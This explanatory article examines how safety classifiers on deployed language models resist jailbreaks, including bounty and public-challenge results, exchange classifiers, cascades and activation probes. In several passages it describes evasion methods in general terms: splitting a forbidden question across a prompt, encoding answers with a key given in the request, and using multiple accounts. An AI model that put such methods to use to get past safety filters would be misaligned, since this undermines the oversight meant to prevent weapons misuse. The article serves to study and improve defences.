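# How well the request filters on deployed AI models hold up against jailbreaks

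## What request filters do and what counts as a jailbreak

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), use automatic request filters. These filters check the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out, or both, and block exchanges that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attack computer networks or cause similar harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system to give such help anyway. Developers, paid outsiders and government institutes search for jailbreaks before and after a model's release, both to repair the filters and to learn how reliable they are.

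In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by closing the model to the public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, and that the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Such disagreements are hard to settle. For biological misuse, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

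### The path of a request

"Safeguards" are all the measures a developer takes against misuse, including filters. When a heavily defended model receives a request, the provider checks the account, then an input classifier screens the request. The model may then refuse, as it was trained to do, and an output classifier screens whatever it writes. The provider may also review the stored exchange later. Providers differ in which of these layers they use and how strict they make them, and each layer works from different information.

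The account check happens before the user submits any text. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of AI developers, lists identity verification, tiers of access and geographic restrictions. The provider learns something about the user from these checks, but nothing about the request. Providers can also use them to loosen the other layers for some users. A medical researcher with a verified reason to discuss pathogens may get a version with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic lets some users reach models without the classifiers' limits on output. A malicious user who uses a respectable person's identity, or opens several accounts, defeats this layer without needing a clever prompt.

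The next filter is the input classifier. A classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that scores text for harmfulness. The input classifier scores the request before there is an answer, so it has to predict what the request will lead to. A bland question can draw out a dangerous answer, and a question full of alarming words may come from a student. The Frontier Model Forum also says that language models prompted to act as classifiers are vulnerable to attackers who split a harmful project into steps that look innocent one at a time, or who spread the steps across accounts.

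If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse by rewarding refusals of harmful requests, as judged by human raters or other AI systems. The same model both judges the request and can answer it, and it sees the whole conversation. But refusal training changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge, so a request with a different wording or setting can still draw that knowledge out. While the model is working, some providers also run a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers of its computation) instead of the text. A probe can detect a problem when the text looks harmless, but engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

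The output classifier reads the answer, so a vague question does not hide harmful content from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates at every token, or word fragment, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a limit. However, a classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content written in code, because only the request explains the code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Another remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

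When a classifier flags a request, the AI developer can do things other than refuse outright. Anthropic sends biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic has also described steering the response by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. The Frontier Model Forum also lists ending the session, human review and, in severe cases, a report to the police.

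Later monitoring can examine more than real-time filters can. Because no user is waiting, a provider can run slower, stronger classifiers, compare many conversations from one account, and find attacks that its real-time filters miss. It can do this only with records it has kept, which reduces users' privacy. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the consultancy Forrester, reports a mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic for Fable 5. Monitoring can lead the provider to close an account or fix a weakness, but only after the user has received the answer.

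All these layers depend on the provider's control of the model. Attackers who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove its guardrails, as Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute explains in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

Developers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concluded that every current technique has flaws, but that layering them gives much stronger protection than any one alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out the same approach, with alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much layering helps depends on whether the layers miss different requests. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same requests,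 5% still do. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that the failures overlap in open-weight models, because the monitors mainly flag what the model would have refused anyway.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier gives each text a numerical score, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold set by the developer. The filter makes an error when a harmful request scores below the threshold and passes, or when a legitimate one scores above it and is blocked (a false positive).

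No threshold lets a filter block every harmful request and allow every harmless one, because the two groups' scores overlap. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner, for example, can ask nearly the same thing. The filter blocks requests that score above the threshold, so lowering it stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To reduce one error without increasing the other, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better. A developer who fears misuse more than complaints can set the threshold low, so that the filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin.

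The number of legitimate users this affects depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. The table adds a lower and a higher threshold for the same traffic.

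| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (R = 99%, F = 0.5%) | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle (R = 95%, F = 0.05%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High (R = 80%, F = 0.005%) | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 13.8% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether the low setting is better depends on how much harm those four requests could have caused.

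The last column equals pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where p is the share of all requests that are harmful, one in 100,000 in the example. For half the blocks to be correct at R = 95%, F would have to fall to about one in 105,000, roughly one-fiftieth of its value in the middle row. Research comparisons often allow a much higher F. Karne sets each filter to flag 1% of ordinary chats, which would mean 100,000 wrong blocks on this traffic.

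Most users would still think the 0.05% filter works well, since it blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. But an employee reviewing its blocks would find that about 98 in every 100 were false alarms. A single block is therefore poor evidence that the user meant harm, and a provider that closed accounts on that basis would mostly close those of innocent users.

The 95% figure also describes only single requests, and attackers rarely stop at one. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, twenty tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, because people learn from their failures. But twenty attempts from one account also leave a record of blocked requests that later monitoring can find.

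### Getting past the refusal, getting past the filter

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse and transforms it into a new prompt T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, decides that the response M(T(P)) fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P because the transformation may have made T(P) unrecognisable. This comparison also excludes cases where the model answers T(P) but the response is of no use for the original purpose.

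Separate filters around the model give the attacker more to do. The disguised request has to score below the input classifier's threshold, the model has to comply, and the answer has to stay below the output classifier's threshold from the first token to the last. These requirements can conflict because a disguise heavy enough to get past a classifier may leave the model unable to give a precise answer. In one of its own tests, Anthropic measured a jailbreak success rate of 86% against a model with only its built-in safety training and 4.4% once the first generation of its classifiers was running.

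Reports of jailbreaks often leave out which layer failed. Developers build their strongest filters for a few subjects, above all biological weapons, and on other subjects the model may have little protection besides its refusal training. Davies gives this as a reason why a model can look robust in its developer's documentation and then, within days, appear on social media saying something toxic. The toxic reply shows that the safeguards for that kind of content failed, but it isn't evidence about the biology filter.

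Jailbreaks also differ in how many forbidden requests they unlock. A partial bypass, also called a narrow or non-universal jailbreak, unlocks one or a few forbidden behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a one-off slip.

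Tests differ in what they count as a "universal" jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues require a method to work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and to produce highly detailed answers. In an account of its safeguards plan, Anthropic says it is most concerned about jailbreaks that work on the majority of questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of developers by the research group FAR.AI, counts a method as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. A method that obtained good answers to 60% of the questions would fit Anthropic's wording but fall short of FAR.AI's threshold, so a count of universal jailbreaks is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

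Developers care about universality because the harms they fear most, such as the making of a biological weapon, take many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system gives a non-expert serious help only if its answers are reliable, cover nearly all the steps where the person needs guidance, and are specific enough to act on. In a hypothetical project that needs ten correct answers, a bypass that delivers each with an independent probability of 80% would deliver all ten about 11% of the time. Asking again helps when the system refuses, but it helps much less when an answer is wrong, because a non-expert cannot tell. Someone with only partial bypasses also has to find a new one for each step that is still blocked, and every search risks discovery.

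A partial bypass may matter as much as a universal one when an attacker needs only one answer. An expert might be missing a single step, and in computer security one working attack program can do damage by itself.

### How testers search

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard in order to measure or improve it. The testers may be the developer's employees, contractors or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute. A bug bounty invites outsiders to try as well and pays them for results. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers accepted participants free access to a model behind the current classifiers and up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak in biology.

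Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain forbidden content. The rate depends on the attacks, questions and judges used. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently from one run to the next, and that two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses and need different fixes.

An attacker develops an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test and adjusts it to that defence's responses. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for instance, the attacker revises its prompts over up to ten attempts. Timm and colleagues' comparison includes only attacks that do not change in response to the target. Their test is therefore a minimum standard, and passing it does not show how well a filter would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

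### From early prompts to dedicated classifiers

One of the first widely known jailbreaks was "Do Anything Now", a text that users shared soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. CNAS describes it as universal, meaning that it made the model answer almost any forbidden question it was added to, whether about weapons, hacking or sex. Developers first responded by training models to refuse more firmly. That did not work well enough, so they began to place separate classifiers before and after the model. In May 2025 Anthropic announced such classifiers on both the inputs and the outputs of a deployed system, restricted to a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone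 build a biological weapon. By January 2026 separate monitors were standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The paper identified their main drawback as the delay and extra computation of having a second model read everything, and proposed activation probes as an alternative that needs less computation.

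## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and the bounties that tested them

The filters that Anthropic put on its models in May 2025 grew out of a research system called Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic had a language model write example requests and answers from these rules, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the examples. It then paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, first in a private bounty and later in a public contest. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private bounty, but one team found one in the public contest within a week.

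### Training filters from written rules

The rules are in ordinary English. The set that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing the most dangerous chemicals, turning them into weapons and getting around export controls. The much longer list of allowed subjects includes household cleaners, school laboratory work, medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes forging an identity card and writing a computer virus, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, because the engineers wanted the classifier to block only that subject.

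The engineers turned the rules into training data using a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to assist with any request, including harmful ones. It wrote requests for the categories in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. When the target changes, engineers can rewrite the rules and generate new data, which is quicker than collecting and labelling examples by hand.

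A classifier trained only on plain English examples could miss the same content in another language or inside a story. The engineers therefore made copies of the examples and translated them, paraphrased them, changed the system prompt, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combined several of these changes. For the version that faced the private bounty, they also gave descriptions of known jailbreak methods to a model and had it invent new attacks. Training on weak attacks can make a classifier worse, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

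All this material could teach a classifier to block chemistry in general. To limit that, the engineers added ordinary harmless requests and answers from contractors, not from customers' conversations. The examples written from the list of allowed subjects also made the classifiers more than 40% better at resisting attacks, although these examples contain no attacks. This is probably because developers choose the threshold by how many harmless requests it blocks. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking more harmless chemistry.

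### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier is a language model that the engineers fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether a request is harmful. They had first tried giving an ordinary model written instructions to do this, but fine-tuning let them correct specific weaknesses and use a smaller, cheaper model.

Claude shows its answer to the user while writing it, so the output classifier scores the answer so far from 0 to 1 after every token. When the system stops an answer, the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

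In training, the classifier sees only the beginning of an answer at each step, but the engineers compare its estimate with the label of the whole answer. Let s_t be the score after token t. The estimate p_t that they train is

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t)

and they push it towards 1 at every position of a harmful answer and towards 0 at every position of a harmless one. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, p_t is simply the current score, so every position gets its own correction and training is stable. By the end, p_t is the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop. A harmless answer has to stay below the threshold at every token, and one high score in the middle of a long answer would end it.

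The output classifier can also stop an answer too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. Where only the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A model then compared these fragments with what an unprotected model would have written and judged 117 of them harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

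The two classifiers worked separately, so neither saw the request and the answer together. Anthropic later named this as one source of the design's weaknesses.

### The private bounty

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic put out a call for testers, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, including university professors, contractors who test language models for a living, and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

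The testers had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system worked. The reward for a jailbreak rose with the number of questions it got the model to answer, up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

Sharma and colleagues summarise the effort as "over 3,000 hours". They estimated it from usage logs, counting a tester as active in any block of time with at least one request. They chose the length of the block so that the totals fitted the hours 69 testers had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high.

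The researchers used a rubric for each question to decide whether a jailbroken answer was good enough to count. They had the helpful-only model write several answers to the question, and a model then listed the details that these answers had in common. Each detail was worth one point. A grading model counted how many of the details appeared in a tester's answer, which passed if it got at least half the average score of the helpful-only model's answers. On one question with a 12-point rubric, five points were enough. Testers learned which of their answers had passed, but not the scores, and for most of the programme they could then resubmit once.

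The testers sent in 113 reports, of which 28 were outside the rules or replaced by later versions. None of the remaining 85 contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. The researchers also applied a stricter standard that required answers to be as detailed as the unguarded model's. No report met it on more than five questions, and no tester met it on more than six across all their reports. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with over 30 reports containing an answer to the easiest and only four containing an answer to the hardest.

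Even the passing answers were often less useful than their scores suggest. Many testers had rephrased a question so harmlessly that Claude gave general technical information, which matched details in the rubric but would not have helped anyone make the weapon. Others had asked for very long answers, which scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. These errors inflate the number of successes, so they don't weaken the finding that no report answered all ten questions. The results under the stricter standard are less certain, because testers earned the reward for half the detail and had no reason to seek more.

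One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Because of a programming error, the system showed up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That distinction would not have mattered to an attacker, and in its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic said it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as real vulnerabilities.

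The researchers also calculated how much partial answers would help an attacker with a long project. They assumed that an attacker completes a step with a probability of 95% after a fully detailed answer and 50% after a half-detailed one. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, which gives a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% chance of completing each step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million with the guarded one. The result depends heavily on treating the steps as independent, and real attackers can notice a mistake and ask again. Sharma and colleagues call the calculation an illustration, not an estimate.

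### From the prototype to a usable filter

The testers attacked a prototype that Anthropic could not have offered to customers. The engineers had set its thresholds for maximum robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, where nearly all traffic is harmless. It was also expensive to run, because the engineers had built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. A filter this strict is much harder to get past, so the private bounty could not show how well a more permissive one would hold up.

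For the next version, the engineers built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They wrote a much longer list of allowed subjects, generated more training data, altered in more ways, and set new thresholds. With rules for the same subjects as in the bounty, this version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts. But the testers had written those prompts against the prototype, and nobody had yet looked for the new version's own weak points.

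Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers with the chemical weapons rules on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts combined published attack methods with others that Anthropic's testers had devised to get past classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten of the test's questions.

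Some of the attacks used methods that the engineers had kept out of the training data, so the result reflects more than memorised examples. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so the test did not include adaptive attacks. The researchers had also thrown out prompts that failed on an unprotected model, which partly explains the high 86%. On a sample of the private bounty's prompts, the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much. Refusal training brought this down to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

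On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. At that rate, 10 million conversations would include about 38,000 more refusals. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running the model alone.

People who work in chemistry would notice the filter more than the average user. In a set of harmless chemistry conversations with real users, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test at the level of doctoral research. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the small ones were not good enough at advanced chemistry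 to identify what was dangerous.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers trained on chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Participants learned whether they had passed from an automatic grader, again a model that compared the answer with an unguarded model's. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

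Nobody passed all the levels in the first five days. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike of Anthropic announced on 9 February that one participant had passed them all, but without a universal jailbreak. Three more finished before the challenge closed. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another winner's method borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and worked on the last one only after the participant fed in parts of the answer. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

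Reports of the challenge usually give 339 participants, over 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours. Sharma and colleagues explain in a footnote that these figures cover only the people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, with more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours spent. The four people who finished the challenge were 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of the larger one. The smaller group is probably the better guide to how skilled attackers fare, but it leaves out everyone who passed no level, so it can't be used to measure how often a first attempt fails.

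According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four participants who finished each spent at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. A method that worked on one question did not automatically work on the next. Participants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth level took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

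The same report scores the passing answers for detail and finds that, on average over the eight questions, they got about 69% of the unguarded model's points. On the second question the passing answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's, 4.8 points against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. The company notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so a more patient attacker might have got more detail out of the same jailbreaks.

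The grader also made mistakes, mostly by refusing to grade. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Sharma and colleagues estimate that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and most participants resubmitted.

### Why the two searches ended differently

Testers found a universal jailbreak in the public search but not in the private one. The two searches used different classifiers and rules, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

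| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Who could take part | 405 invited, 183 active | anyone; 13,960 tried, 339 passed a level |
| Subject | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Points needed to pass, compared with the unguarded model's average | half | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
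| Feedback | usually one resubmission per report | automatic grader, many attempts |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The public challenge's pass mark was no easier than the private bounty's. On seven of its eight questions, participants needed the same score, more than half of the unguarded model's points. The 339 participants did not spend more time than the private testers, although all 13,960 users together did.

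The feedback was probably more important. A method that takes 40 rounds of grading on a single question could hardly have been developed in a programme that allowed only one resubmission. Outside a contest, an attacker would have no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it in a laboratory. But the private testers also knew more about their results than a real attacker would, and they still found no universal jailbreak.

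The choice of questions may also have contributed. In the private bounty, some questions were several times easier to jailbreak than others, and a universal jailbreak had to work on the hardest of them. The public challenge had fewer questions, all in one field. It was also open to people Anthropic might never have thought to invite.

The outcomes could have differed by chance even if everything else had been equal. If the private testers had found universal jailbreaks at the public rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Counting the 10,000 hours of all public users gives a lower rate, which makes finding none even more likely. A rate based on a single success is very uncertain, which is another reason not to conclude much from the difference between none and one.

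Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the challenge, so that participants had a fixed target. With a deployed model, it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly set off the filter and fixed the weakness they were using. This would have made the 33 hours or more of trial and error riskier for an attacker. It would have helped much less against somebody who found a finished jailbreak on the internet, because only the first person to find a jailbreak has to search for it. For this reason, Anthropic treats publicly available universal jailbreaks as the main danger in its safeguards report.

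### Testing the filters for deployment

The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 differed from those tested in either contest. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust because they were smaller than the challenge's and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. In an automated test on successful attacks from the earlier bounty, the new system blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older one that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. The test covered only attacks Anthropic already knew about, so it still needed people to look for new ones.

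That month, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty on HackerOne, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty ended on 18 May. Four days later, the company moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4 and began to accept reports of biology jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites. Rewards at this stage ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, according to the safeguards report. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak took 50 hours to find. It also planned to watch for black markets where a jailbreak might sell for more.

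The bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract forbidden information. In most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic tested one of these jailbreaks, which an expert had developed, in a trial with 24 people who had a scientific education but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had the filtered model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group.

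The trial measures capability gain more directly than a rubric score does, because it tests what people can do with the answers. But with eight people in a group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at the start and got an extra day to make up for it. Anthropic says the result applies to one jailbreak.

Bounty reports also supply training data. When a tester reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5%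 of a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions, up from 17.9%.

Anthropic expected such repairs to keep highly effective public jailbreaks rare, with one available on at most 10–20% of days. It based this estimate on how hard its testers had found it to discover jailbreaks and how fast it could respond. There was no record of deployed use yet.

### The standing programme

The bounty has since become permanent. People apply through a form. Anthropic reviews applications as they come in and sends invitations through HackerOne. Participants may use their free access to the model only for authorised testing, and can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic sometimes adds shorter programmes to test unreleased classifiers.

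Participants can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which they receive after joining. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. A tester who finds a way to get only one dangerous answer therefore has little financial reason to report it to this program. Ordinary security flaws, such as a way into Anthropic's computer systems, go to a different reporting channel. A separate bounty for cyber jailbreaks followed in July 2026.

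Every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models under test, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever participants submit.

Much of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak would help attackers and the questions themselves could be dangerous. But it also prevents outsiders from counting the reports or checking how Anthropic graded them. After the public challenge, the company published how many people tried, how many passed, the winners' names and the grader's mistakes. The terms of the standing programme let Anthropic alone decide whether to publish such details.

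## Anthropic's second-generation classifiers of 2026

Anthropic's first filters scored the request and the answer separately. Attackers learned to split the harmful content between the two so that neither looked dangerous by itself. In early 2026 the company presented a replacement that reads the request and answer together and needs 3.5% as much computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three changes that led to the replacement and compares how often paid testers got past each version.

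### Harm split between request and answer

In one attack, the attacker breaks a forbidden question into pieces, scatters them through a longer harmless text and has the model put them back together. The input classifier scores the text while the question is still in pieces, so it may not block it.

Another method is to have the model disguise its answer. An output classifier that sees only the answer can learn to recognise some disguises, such as a common encoding, but it can't decode those whose key is in the request. Attackers can also combine the two methods in one prompt.

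Prompts like these tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right. Under two attacks that each split the question and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the model kept about 15% of its lead over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

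Someone using the more damaging attack would get very poor advice. But the gap between the two results worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less. Neither attack used a disguise that needs a key from the request, so the test does not show how much ability the model loses with such disguises.

### Reading the request and the answer together

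The first change was to replace both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request before the model starts to answer, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of the whole conversation. It keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so it does not have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

Anthropic's engineers did not train a new classifier. They gave their existing input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answers to read as well as the requests. This makes it harder to hide an answer behind a key given in the request, because the classifier also sees the key. It also helps against requests split into pieces, which often become recognisable once the model begins to reassemble them, because the result resembles the coded messages that the engineers had already trained the classifier to block.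 The old output classifier was a smaller model, so the new arrangement cost about 50% more to run.

Anthropic tested both versions in its bug bounty. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one jailbreak that worked on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers earns at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answer. They set the thresholds of both versions to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, so that neither version could do better by being stricter.

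The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers in about 695,000 attempts. They found two in the exchange classifier in about 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two in the exchange classifier also worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

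The two systems protected different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Their reasoning is plausible, since refusal training had stopped few of the attacks from the 2024 bounty.

### A first stage that escalates instead of refusing

The exchange classifier was more robust but took more compute to run, and nearly all the conversations it checked were harmless. The second change was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs less compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

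The system refuses an exchange only if the second stage also finds it harmful, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing. But the first stage must miss few attacks, because the second checks only what the first flags. If the first stage flagged 98% of attacks and the second stage flagged 95% of those, the cascade would stop only 93%. The engineers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming. At that setting, the first stage also flagged about 10% of all traffic. Refusing that many requests would be impractical, but checking them again is feasible.

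The first-stage classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second, which the engineers had built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software, which would have cut the cost threefold even without a first stage.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. They needed 33 hours on average to find one. None of the five worked on all eight questions.

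In an earlier abstract of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues presented this cascade as the finished, "production-grade" system and said their tests had demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks. In a footnote to the full paper, they add that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote does not give the number of jailbreaks found or the time needed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also published an automated attack on filters of this kind.

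Participants in the bounty made several hundred thousand attempts without finding a kind of jailbreak that other people were able to find. The bounty's result was therefore correct for those participants but misleading about what a skilled attacker could do.

### A classifier inside the model

The first stage processed ten times as much traffic as the second and used a third as much compute per unit of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. To save much more, the engineers had to reduce that stage's compute, so their third change was to replace it with a linear probe.

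While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z_t = W · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum z_t, called a logit, can be any number, and a positive logit means that the exchange is more likely harmful than not. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, and a logit of 2 becomes 88%.

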